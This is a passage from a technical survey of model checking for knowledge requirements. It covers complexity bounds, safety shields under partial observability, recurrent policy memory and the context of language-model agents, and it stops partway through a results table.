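A program that checks requirements on knowledge has to solve the *model-checking problem*, which is to decide, given a finite system, a view and a formula, whether the formula is true at time 0 of every run. On the observational view, a system with a thousand states gives the agent at most a thousand local states. Under perfect recall the agent can have infinitely many, so the program needs a finite representation of them, and in some cases no such representation exists.

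Computer scientists classify such problems by how fast the required time or memory grows with the input, which here is the system and the formula together:

- *PTIME*: the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.
- *PSPACE*: the memory grows no faster than a fixed power, but the time may grow exponentially.
- *Polynomial hierarchy*: a series of levels between PTIME and PSPACE, for questions such as "is there an x such that for every y…?" with a fixed number of alternations.
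- *EXPSPACE*: the memory may grow exponentially. In 2-EXPSPACE it may grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and each higher number adds another exponential to the tower.
- *Non-elementary*: no tower of fixed height is enough for all inputs.
- *Undecidable*: no program gives the right answer for every input.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

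The cost also depends on the temporal language. *Linear time* uses the operators X, G and U on their own, while *branching time* adds "in some possible continuation" or "in every possible continuation" to each.

Finally, the computation needed for checking depends on whether formulas can mention common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Engelhardt and colleagues define it using chains of points in which, at each step, at least one member of the group cannot tell the current point from the next. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every point that such chains can reach from the actual one. For a single agent, common knowledge is the same as ordinary knowledge.

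In the table, d is one plus the number of times nested knowledge operators change from one agent to another. It is 1 for K_A φ and K_A ¬K_A φ, and 2 for K_A K_B φ. Most of the results come from Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2024), who collect the known bounds and prove several new ones in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*.

| View | Agents | Common knowledge | Linear time | Branching time |
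|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | any number | allowed | PSPACE-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Clock | any number | allowed | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE, and hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Perfect recall | one | same as K | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | several, fixed d | no | (d − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (d − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | several, any d | no | decidable, non-elementary | decidable, non-elementary |
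| Perfect recall | several | allowed | undecidable | undecidable |

Here 0-EXPSPACE means PSPACE. The rows for perfect recall apply with and without a clock.

The entry for the clock view and branching time corrects an earlier one. In *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (2011), Huang and van der Meyden claimed that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano repeated the claim in a 2019 conference paper, *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, but withdrew the claim in 2024 after van der Meyden confirmed that the proof establishes only hardness for each level of the polynomial hierarchy.

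Adding K can make checking harder even in the rows where it seems to make no difference. Those rows show no increase because checking linear-time formulas without K is already PSPACE-complete. Engelhardt and colleagues explain that requirements are usually short and systems large, so in practice it matters most how checking time grows with the system while the formula stays the same. Without K, the time grows only linearly. Under perfect recall, a single fixed formula about one agent can already make the problem PSPACE-hard. On the clock view, for any given level of the polynomial hierarchy, there are fixed formulas that make the problem hard for that level.

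### Sets of states, and sets of sets

Checking knowledge under perfect recall takes so much computation with several agents because they reason about one another's information. *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* (Cohen and Lomuscio, 2010) gives a small example. In a simplified version, a sender holds a message for a random number of steps and then sends it. The message arrives either immediately or one step later.

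The system has three states: W (the sender still has the message), T (the message is in transit) and D (the receiver has it). From W, the system can stay in W or go to T or D. From T, it goes to D, where it stays. The sender sees only whether it still has the message, and the receiver sees only whether the message has arrived. The table follows a run in which the message arrives at time 2 without delay.

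| Time | State | Sender's information set | Receiver's information set | Receiver's set of pairs (state, sender's set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W | {W} | {W} | (W, {W}) |
| 1 | W | {W} | {W, T} | (W, {W}) and (T, {T, D}) |
| 2 | D | {T, D} | {D} | (D, {T, D}) and (D, {D}) |
| 3 | D | {D} | {D} | (D, {D}) |

The two ordinary information sets are the first layer. They show that the receiver knows of the delivery at time 2 and the sender at time 3, but not whether the receiver knows that the sender knows. The receiver's set is {D} at both times, but at time 2 the receiver can't tell whether the message was delayed. If it was, the sender already knows that it has arrived. If it wasn't, the sender thinks it may still be in transit.

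The last column is the second layer. For each state the receiver considers possible, it lists what the sender may consider possible. At time 3 the only pair left is (D, {D}), so the receiver knows that the sender knows the state is D.

Three states allow seven non-empty information sets. They allow twelve pairs of a state and a set containing it, and those pairs can form 4,095 non-empty sets. Only five of these 4,095 sets occur in this system, but in the worst case each change of agent in the formula adds another exponential. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, gives the same reason for the non-elementary complexity.

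One layer can be checked in PSPACE because the checker can follow one run at a time and store only each agent's current information set, which takes one bit per state. In the second layer, even a single set can need exponentially many bits.

In this example, Cohen and Lomuscio show that n levels of "the receiver knows that the sender knows" take exactly n steps after the message arrives. Another level always remains, so the delivery never becomes common knowledge. No fixed number of levels is enough to check common knowledge, and because the problem is undecidable, no other method works for every system either.

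These layers do not arise on the clock view, because every agent's information set comes from the same larger set, the states possible at the current time. Huang and van der Meyden attach this set to each state and then check the formula as on the observational view, including any nested or common knowledge.

### Cheaper cases under perfect recall

Engelhardt and colleagues prove that the linear-time problem is in PSPACE, even with common knowledge, if the agents can communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano show that the same bound holds for synchronous agents that never learn, in branching time as well.

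Restricting the formulas can also make checking faster. Cohen and Lomuscio study formulas about the present and past, and require them to hold at every moment of every run. In their *positive* formulas, negation applies only to basic facts, and the other operators are "and", "or", K, "at the previous moment" and "at every moment so far". Checking a positive formula takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however many agents' knowledge the formula nests, but exponential in the length of the formula. For *negative* formulas, which use "the agent considers it possible that" in place of K, their bound on the time is exponential in the size of the system.

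The know-before-acting requirement G(a → K φ) falls under the positive case if φ is a basic fact about the present. To refute it, a checker needs only two histories with the same observations, one ending with the agent doing a and the other ending with φ false. The checker can follow both histories at once, which involves at most n² pairs of states in a system with n states.

The act-when-known requirement G(K φ → a) falls under the negative case. To refute it, the checker must find a history in which the agent fails to do a although φ is true at the end of *every* history with the same observations. Two histories cannot establish that, so the checker needs the information set, and there may be 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. Therefore, even under perfect recall, it can take fairly little computation to check that an agent never does a without knowing φ, but much more to check that it always does a when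 it knows φ.

Checking knowledge about the past can take a lot of computation even for one agent. Bollig and colleagues study formulas that combine past and future, allow deadlines counted in steps, and never put one agent's K inside another's. An engineer can use them to require that an observer knows a fault has occurred within D steps of the fault, or that an observer never knows a secret event has occurred. Checking such formulas under perfect recall is EXPSPACE-complete, but it is PSPACE-complete if they have neither past operators nor deadlines.

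The problem is EXPSPACE-hard even with one agent, a single K and no deadlines. The difficulty comes from the notes about earlier events that accompany the states in the information set. There can be exponentially many different notes, so one set may no longer fit into polynomial memory.

The hardness proof encodes an exponentially wide grid of tiles in a run, with two markers that the observer cannot see. The markers could be on any two tiles, so a single K operator can test whether every tile fits the one above it.

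### What the tools support

The observational view is the easiest to build into a tool. Whether K φ is true depends only on the current observation, so the checker can test whether φ holds in every reachable state with that observation. It then marks the states where K φ is true and treats K φ like a basic fact in the rest of the formula.

MCMAS, an open-source model checker for systems with several agents, supports only the current-observation view in its standard version. According to Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, MCK supports that view, the clock view and both kinds of perfect recall. But Engelhardt and colleagues note that tools for perfect recall severely restrict how formulas may combine knowledge and time. Belardinelli and colleagues say that MCK handles perfect recall for only one agent because the problem is undecidable for two or more, but that is true only when formulas include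 common knowledge.

A modeller can use an observational checker for an agent with a finite memory by making the memory part of the state. If the number of agents is fixed and the modeller supplies the memory as a finite machine, the complexity class stays the same. If the memory is a window, the model can grow exponentially with the window's length.

Belardinelli and colleagues built windows into an extension of MCMAS and tested it on two systems, using a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz processor and 16 GB of RAM. In the first system, a sender transmits random numbers from 1 to N over an unreliable channel, and the receiver sends an acknowledgement once it has received N different numbers in N consecutive steps. The second is the system of trains sharing a tunnel. The table gives their results for N = 3 and for ten trains. Each time is the total for building the model and checking the formula.

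| Window | N = 3: reachable states | N = 3: seconds | Ten trains: reachable states | Ten trains: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.005 | 3,840 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 51 | 0.03 | 335,000 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 123 | 0.3 | 78 million | 2.1 |
| 3 | 267 | 77 | 1.9 billion | 14 |
| 4 | 555 | 667 | not reported | not reported |

The number of states is a poor guide to how long MCMAS takes. It took eleven minutes for 555 states but only 14 seconds for 1.9 billion. MCMAS represents sets of states by *binary decision diagrams*, which can be small even for a huge set if the set is regular enough.

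For N = 4, the receiver's condition makes sense only with a window of at least 4. Building that model took more than 5,000 seconds, and Belardinelli and colleagues report no verdict. They conclude that performance is manageable in some important examples "for sizes up to around 10", but the longest window in their results is 4. Neither of the formulas they tested contains K, so the times show the effect of storing longer histories, not how long it takes to check knowledge.

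### When the observational view gives the wrong verdict

An observational checker gives the right result if the agent's observation in the model includes everything the agent remembers. Otherwise, the checker can reject a safe design or approve an unsafe one, depending on the requirement.

Suppose the sender in the earlier example keeps a backup of the message and may erase it only if it knows the message has arrived. It erases the backup at the second moment when it no longer has the message. By then the message must have arrived, and a sender that remembers its previous observation knows this. On the observational view, the sender sees the same thing whether the message is in transit or delivered, so the checker reports a violation. The designer may then waste time repairing a sender that works.

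Suppose the sender must never find out that the message has arrived. On the observational view, the design meets this requirement, so the checker approves it. But a sender with a window of 1 finds out no later than one step after sending. Adding a clock to the model does not expose the mistake, because at any time from 1 onwards the sender may have only just sent the message.

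## Recurrent policies and the hidden state as memory

In the earlier examples, a designer decides what the agent stores. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and training also shapes what it remembers. A common design for agents that see only part of their environment is the *recurrent policy*, a neural network that carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, describe such a network by an update function and an output function. If h(m), o(m) and a(m) are the hidden state, observation and action at time m, then:

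h(m) = u(h(m − 1), a(m − 1), o(m)) and a(m) = g(h(m))

The function u is a memory map that also takes the agent's last action as input, so the hidden state can serve as the local state. Two histories are then indistinguishable exactly when they lead to the same hidden state. The network's weights are fixed after training, so they do not help the agent tell points apart.

### A warning five steps ago

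A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a finite memory. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of memory nodes, a starting node and two rules. One rule selects the action and the other selects the next node, both based on the current node and observation. The local state is therefore the pair of node and observation.

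Suppose a gas leak may start at any moment or never, and once started it continues. A lamp flashes for one step when the leak starts. Two controllers each have two bits of memory, which here include the current observation. Controller A stores the previous and current state of the lamp. Controller B stores whether the lamp has ever flashed and whether it is lit now. In the table, the leak starts at time 1.

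| Time | Lamp | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | lit | 01 | 11 |
| 2 | dark | 10 | 10 |
| 3 to 6 | dark | 00 | 10 |

At time 6, five steps after the flash, A has the memory 00, which it would also have if there were no leak. B has the memory 10, which occurs only after a flash, so B knows that gas is leaking.

Suppose the controller may light a torch only if it knows that there is no leak. B can meet this requirement by lighting the torch only when its memory is 00. A has as many bits as B, but it never knows that there is no leak, because its memory is also 00 long after a leak has started. It can therefore meet the requirement only by never lighting the torch.

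Hudák and colleagues also allow both rules to be random. If B recorded a flash with a probability of only 99%, its memory could be 00 after a leak had started. B would then never know there was no leak, even in runs without one, because a very unlikely run rules out K just as a likely one does.

### Beliefs and their supports

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe such environments as *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. A POMDP specifies the probability P(t | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state t, the probability O(o | t) of observation o in state t, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent's history includes its actions as well as its observations.

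The *belief* b assigns each state its probability given this history. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state t is proportional to:

O(o | t) × the sum over all s of P(t | s, a) · b(s)

As Lambrechts and colleagues explain, an agent that knows its belief can choose the action with the best expected reward without knowing anything else about its history.

The *support* of a belief is the set of states with a probability above zero. It follows the update rule that Barrière and colleagues give for information sets, except that the possible next states depend on the agent's action and one state can produce several observations. The support is therefore the information set of an agent with perfect recall that also remembers its actions.

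Knowledge of the current state depends only on the support. Suppose a valve is shut with probability 0.9, nobody moves it, and a gauge shows its true position 80% of the time. After one reading of "shut", the probability that the valve is shut rises to 0.973, and after five consecutive "shut" readings it is 0.9999. Both positions remain in the support, so the agent never knows that the valve is shut. If it must know this before cutting the pipe, it can never cut it, however long it waits. If the gauge never showed "shut" for an open valve, the agent would know the valve was shut after one reading of "shut".

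In many applications a small risk is acceptable. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026), for example, describes robot controllers whose safety guarantees hold with a certain probability over a limited time. Unlike know-before-acting requirements, requirements of this kind don't carry over to finer views. Suppose the agent may cut only when the probability that the valve is shut is at least 0.99. If it remembers only two readings of "shut", the probability is 0.993 and it may cut. If it also remembers an earlier reading of "open", the probability is 0.973 and it may not.

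### Shields

A *shield* is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields that use only the support. The designer lists bad states, which the agent must never enter, and goal states, which it must eventually reach with probability one. A support is *winning* if some policy starting from it can guarantee both conditions. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result is winning.

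The shield allows an action only if that action cannot lead to a bad state from any state in the support. This is a know-before-acting requirement, because the agent takes an action only if it would know with perfect recall that the action is safe. It isn't enough for each state in the support to have some safe action, because the safe action may differ between states, as it does for Naumov and Tao's traveller at the fork.

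Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six simulated worlds. In one, a rover must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. In another, the agent must reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. The table shows how often an agent broke the safety rules over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active only for the first 1,000 episodes.

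| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always active | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues describe these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals. Without a shield, the agent therefore broke the rules in 63% of the training episodes. The theory predicts zero violations when the shield's model matches the simulated world, so the zeros mainly confirm that the program works as intended.

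Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the support as an additional input but no shield. These agents still made unsafe choices. Their input contained all the information needed to avoid the bad states, but they had not learned to use it.

Building a shield requires knowing which transitions in the POMDP are possible, but not their probabilities. If the shield's model contains transitions that cannot happen, the support may be too large, which makes a shield that only has to keep the agent out of bad states more cautious than necessary. If a possible transition is missing, the support may leave out the actual state, and the shield may allow a disastrous action. One sentence in the paper by Carr and colleagues states this the wrong way round, but their definition and theorem are correct.

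There can be exponentially many supports, as with information sets in general, so shields can take a long time to compute. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the environment into parts, compute a shield for each and allow an action only if all these shields allow it. For a maze of 10 by 10 squares, this reduced the computation time from 598 to 55 seconds. For 20 by 20 squares, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the separate shields took 27 minutes.

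### When the shield stores more than the policy

A shield that tracks the support may guard a policy that has only its current observation. The robot in the earlier example sees the valve at time 0 and a closed door from time 1 on. Its policy is to cut the pipe at the closed door whenever the shield allows it, which is only if the valve was shut at time 0. When the robot cuts, K shut is true on the shield's view but false on the policy's.

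The shield's guarantee therefore applies only to the shield and policy together, not to the policy alone. Their combined local state determines whether the robot cuts.

The result also depends on what counts as an observation. Carr and colleagues implemented their 2022 shields as a mask that limits the policy to the allowed actions. If the policy receives the mask as an input, its observation includes whether the cut is allowed. When the cut is allowed, the agent knows that the valve is shut, because the shield never allows the cut when the valve is open.

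The violations after a sudden switch-off may have occurred because an agent that has always had a shield never learned which actions to avoid. In the gradual version, the shield blocked unsafe actions less and less often, so the agent experienced the bad results of some of them and learned to avoid them. In the reward curves for these two tests, the agents kept the support as an input after the shield was gone. If the violation counts come from the same agents, those agents had enough information but used it poorly. Carr and colleagues add that a policy trained with the support as an input cannot run without it.

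A shield can also store less than the policy. As long as its set of possible states always includes the actual state, it may block safe actions but will not allow unsafe ones. The approximate belief in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) can fail this condition. It uses only a window of recent observations and actions and an assumed probability distribution over the states just before the window. If that distribution gives probability zero to a state that was possible, the belief's support may omit the actual state, and a shield that relied on that support could allow a fatal action.

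### A single number that holds the whole history

The hidden state of a neural network consists of real numbers, and even one real number can hold an entire history. Suppose a policy in the gas example reads 1 when the lamp is dark and 2 when it is lit. Its hidden state is a single number, which starts at 0 and changes by this rule:

h(m) = h(m − 1) / 10 + o(m)

After one flash and five dark readings, the hidden state is 1.11112. Its digits list the readings from the latest to the earliest, so no two histories lead to the same hidden state and the policy has perfect recall.

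Suppose the policy sounds an alarm whenever the hidden state is at least 2, which is exactly when the lamp is lit. Five steps after the flash, the agent still knows about the leak, since without a leak its hidden state would be 1.11111. The hidden state holds the whole history, but the policy uses only the latest reading, so this difference in the fifth decimal place will never affect what it does.

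A computer stores numbers with limited precision. If it rounds the hidden state to two decimal places after each step, the policy has a window of exactly 2. Real networks can store much more. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) uses hidden states of 64 numbers in one experiment. At 32 bits per number, this gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, enough to distinguish all histories for about two thousand steps when each observation has two possible values. In the example, random noise in the hidden state would blur old readings much sooner, because each step makes their effect ten times smaller.

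### What trained networks keep

To study which information training preserves, Lambrechts and colleagues trained five types of recurrent network on maze and hiking tasks. They estimated the *mutual information* between hidden states and beliefs, which measures how much, on average, knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, mutual information rose for beliefs about the parts of the environment that mattered for the best action and fell for beliefs about the parts that didn't. Networks with higher mutual information also tended to earn more reward.

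The networks may still be able to distinguish histories despite the fall. If every history leads to a different hidden state, as in the example with the digits, the hidden state fully determines every belief, both before and after training. Lambrechts and colleagues used a second neural network to find a lower bound on the mutual information, so a lower estimate may mean only that this second network could extract less of the information in the hidden state.

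Leeftink and colleagues argue that a hidden state doesn't need to represent the full belief, because the best action depends only on how the expected future cost would change if the state of the environment changed slightly. They tested this on a simulated, partly observable electrical system and measured how well a linear formula could recover the system's full state from the hidden state. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Policies trained only on reward scored between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on the type of network. Also training the hidden state to track the change in future cost raised the lowest of these scores from 0.81 to 0.97. The formula's output was compared with the state on the best possible trajectory from the same start, so a low score may also mean that the policy strayed from this trajectory.

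*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that simple linear memories can identify the current state with an error close to zero if the environment's transitions are nearly deterministic. An error here means that the highest-scoring state is not the actual one.

All these measures are averages or probabilities. If every hidden state can occur in more than one state of the environment, the agent never knows which one it is in, even if its hidden state identifies the right one 999 times out of 1,000. High scores are good evidence that a policy usually has the information it needs, but they cannot show that it meets a requirement to know something before acting.

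In some designs, the policy cannot directly access everything the network carries forward. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a network that computes an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty from its internal memory, and passes only these two to the part that chooses actions. Two histories may therefore give the same estimate and uncertainty now but different ones later, because their internal memories still differ. Treating only the estimate and uncertainty as the local state would underestimate what the network stores.

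### Which hidden states should count as the same?

Treating hidden states as the same when they are within some tolerance can remove irrelevant differences, but it does not give a proper view because closeness is not transitive. Suppose the tolerance is 4 and the possible hidden states are 0, 3 and 6. Then 0 counts as the same as 3, and 3 as the same as 6, but 0 does not count as the same as 6. If φ is true at 0 and 3 but false at 6, the agent knows φ at 0 but not at 3. Since it cannot tell 0 from 3, at 0 it does not know that it knows φ.

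Rounding avoids this problem because every hidden state then belongs to exactly one group. But it can separate two almost equal values on either side of a boundary, and it can produce far too many groups. Hudák and colleagues point out that rounding each number in the hidden state separately makes the number of memory nodes grow exponentially. With 64 numbers and three possible values for each, there are about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations. The distance between two hidden states is also a poor guide to whether the difference matters, since another policy might base its actions on the fifth decimal place.

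Another approach is to group two hidden states together if the policy would act the same way from both, now and after every possible sequence of further observations. The same observation then takes every state in a group to the same next group, so the groups form a memory map. The next table applies this grouping to the policy with the digits at time 3 and shows whether the agent knows about the leak.

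| Readings | Exact hidden state | Known, exact | Known, two decimals | Known, grouped by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.111 | no | no | no |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.112 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.121 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.211 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2.111 | yes | yes | yes |

The alarm sounds only in the last row. All three columns meet the know-before-acting requirement, that the alarm sound only if the agent knows about the leak. Moses's theorem about preconditions guarantees this for exact hidden states and for groups, because each determines the action.

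The act-when-known requirement is that the alarm sounds whenever the agent knows about the leak. The agent fails it when knowledge is defined by the exact hidden state or by the hidden state rounded to two decimals, but passes when hidden states are grouped by behaviour. With grouping, an agent that had the information and ignored it still passes. An engineer should therefore test this requirement on the exact hidden state, and do the same for a secrecy requirement if an outsider could read the network's memory.

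Nobody can test a large network on every possible future, so Hudák and colleagues sample a trained network's behaviour and extract a finite-state controller that imitates it. One method arranges the sampled histories in a tree and merges two histories if the actions that follow them are not statistically different, which approximates grouping by later behaviour. The other trains a second network with a fixed number of memory nodes. The model checker Storm then computes the controller's exact expected result on pairs of environment state and memory node. In the table, higher values are better.

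| Task | Environment states | Original network, simulated | Merged histories | Second network, 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20 nodes) | 8.54 |
| Communication network | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11 nodes) | −12.71 |
| Evading a pursuer | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4 nodes) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 nodes) | 0.58 |

In these tasks, three memory nodes and the current observation are enough for nearly the same performance, so the networks seem to have used little of their hidden states' capacity. But in a harder task, where one policy had to work in thousands of variants of an environment, the performance gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the second network keep continuous values instead of a few nodes, it matched the original, so the gap came from the limit on memory.

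Storm's result applies to the controller, and the original network may behave differently on histories outside the sample. An engineer who needs the guarantee should therefore deploy the controller rather than the network.

Even then, a guarantee about expected reward may not extend to knowledge. The second network chooses its next memory node at random, using a softmax function that gives every node a probability above zero. After the first step, any node can therefore follow any history, so the current node rules out no state that the current observation allows. Tiny probabilities hardly affect the expected reward, but they remove all the knowledge of the current state that the memory was supposed to provide. To check a know-before-acting requirement that depends on this memory, the engineer would have to set the tiny probabilities to zero and verify the changed controller again.

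## Language-model agents and the context as memory

A language model turns one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, into another. Its weights do not change during use, so by itself it carries nothing from one call to the next. A language-model agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output and assembles the input for the next call. What the agent remembers therefore depends on this program.

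### The agent loop

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a loop that most popular coding agents share, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI:

1. The agent program starts the context with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions, and descriptions of the available tools.
2. It waits for a message from the user and adds it to the context.
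3. If the context has become too long, the program shortens it.
4. The program sends the context to the model and adds the model's response. The response may request tools, for example to read a file or run a command.
5. If it does, the program runs the tools, adds their results and goes back to step 3. If not, it shows the response to the user and goes back to step 2.

When a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file, the model may request the file's contents the first time it is called, a change to one line the second time and a test run the third time. By the third call, the context contains the user's message, the file and everything the model has written. The agent's observations are the user's messages and the tool results, and its actions are the tool requests. From here on, one step means one call to the model.

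Every model has a *context window*, the largest number of tokens it accepts in one call. Agents often store the full transcript of a session, but once the program has shortened the context, later calls receive only the shortened version. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost of summarising the full transcript afresh for every user query. With Claude Fable 5, reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would cost 13 dollars and take at least 26 minutes.

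### Four candidates for the local state

The stored transcript can therefore contain facts that the model no longer receives. This leaves an analyst with at least four candidates for the agent's local state:

- the current context;
- the context and the agent's stores, meaning all files and searchable databases that its tools can open;
- the full log of the session;
- the model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it processes the current context.

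Suppose an agent tests a payment module at step 100 and reads that the tests passed. The log keeps this result, but the agent program later removes it from the context, and the agent has no tool for opening the log. At step 400 a user asks the agent to release the module. Let φ be "the payment tests passed at step 100". In another possible run the tests failed, and the agent has the same context at step 400. The table shows whether K φ is true at step 400 in this story and two variants.

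| Local state | Result only in the log | Test script also saved it to a file | Result still in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | no | no | yes |
| Context and stores | no | yes | yes |
| Full log | yes | yes | yes |
| Activations | no | no | yes |

The activations add no information to the context because the model computes them from it. The log includes old results that no file holds, and the files in the stores may contain facts that the agent has never read. If the local state includes every file the agent can open, an agent with access to a company's archive "knows" the whole archive from its first step.

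Within a single call, the model's output depends only on the context, so by Moses's rule of thumb the context is the right basis for judging that decision. The log suits an investigator who wants to find out what the agent had ever seen.

Choosing the wrong local state can hide a fault. Suppose the agent releases the module at step 400 without checking anything. In the run where the tests passed, an auditor who takes the log as the local state finds that K φ was true at the release, so the agent seems to have known φ before acting. But the model receives the same context in the run where the tests failed, so it can release the module there too. An auditor who takes the context as the local state can detect this fault from the successful run alone.

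### Knowing a fact and being able to look it up

If the test script saved its result to a file, the agent can open the file at step 400. The result then enters the context, and K φ is true at step 401. An agent can find out whether φ is true if it has an action that makes X(K φ ∨ K ¬φ) true. Having such an action does not satisfy a requirement to know φ before acting, because the formula describes what the agent will know at the next step. The agent has to open the file first and release the module afterwards.

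To use a stored record, the agent needs a context that gives it a reason to look and a query that finds the record. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks why "that" crashed. The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a search for text that resembles the question may return something else. The record must also be up to date. If somebody has changed the payment module since step 100, the file shows only that an older version passed.

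The distinction also affects act-when-known requirements. Suppose the agent must warn the user whenever it knows that a test has failed. If the failure is recorded only in the log and the agent gives no warning, it violates the requirement on the log view but meets it on the context view. On the context view, the agent has forgotten the failure. A designer who finds both results unsatisfactory can require the agent to open the test report before every release.

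### Perfect recall while the context is complete

Until the agent program removes something, each context is the previous one with new entries at the end. The present context therefore determines all the earlier ones, so the agent has perfect recall. The agent also remembers its own actions, which the perfect recall view includes only if the environment shows them. The agent can count its calls, so the view is synchronous if one measures time in calls. It need not be synchronous in clock time, because a tool may take a second or a day to answer.

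Some agent programs delete the model's intermediate reasoning from later calls. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) implements this as one of its strategies for managing contexts. With that reasoning deleted, the agent remembers what it did but may forget why, like the player in Halpern's example who forgets his plan.

### What the activations keep

The models in these agents are usually *transformers*. A transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. It predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. If two contexts led to the same final hidden state, the model would give the same prediction after both.

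Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that with probability one, all different prompts lead to different final hidden states. They make these assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every block of layers has at least one *attention head*, a component that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.
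- The network's functions are *real-analytic*, which means that near every point a power series describes them exactly.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For two given prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This one is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token that differs to the last position. Random initial weights therefore make the two hidden states equal with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. It stays zero during training,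 because a gradient step cannot flatten a region of weights that has volume into a set with none.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model in this second test. That fits Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's 50,000 tokens would give only about 13 billion. The second test varied only the last token, while the more relevant case for an agent is two long contexts that differ in one early tool result. For that case, the theorem is better evidence than the tests.

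The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. *Quantisation*, which stores numbers with very few bits, makes the rounding coarser, and Nikolaou and colleagues say it can cause collisions. But they found no collisions in three models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the smallest distance between final hidden states was 1.5 to 5.2 times as large as before quantisation.

Some different long prompts must produce the same hidden state, so a hidden state isn't guaranteed to identify its prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, and the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so two contexts that occur in practice may share a hidden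 state extremely rarely.

This matters less if the local state includes the hidden states at all positions, which the model also uses. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from such states in GPT-2 without error. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search method and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. These prompts are far shorter than an agent's context, but the results support treating the context and the full activations as the same view, although the context is much easier to inspect.

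### Information that models fail to use

Like a recurrent policy, a language model can hold information without using it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a version of the shell game. There are 100 tables, each with three balls under five cups, and the context lists a sequence of cup swaps. The model then has to say where the balls are on one table. The answer follows from the context, so an agent with this context knows it in the logical sense.

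At 512,000 tokens, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 answered nearly all questions that only required finding a fact in the context. In the cup game and two similar tasks, they often did no better than simple baselines, such as guessing the positions at random. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks with code, so the results show the limits of what the models can do by reading alone. An agent that can run a script might do much better.

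Zeng and colleagues tested whole agents on tasks such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails. They kept the instructions the same but added courses, announcements and messages. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed at each environment size, measured by the number of tokens needed to read the whole environment.

| Model (context window) | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
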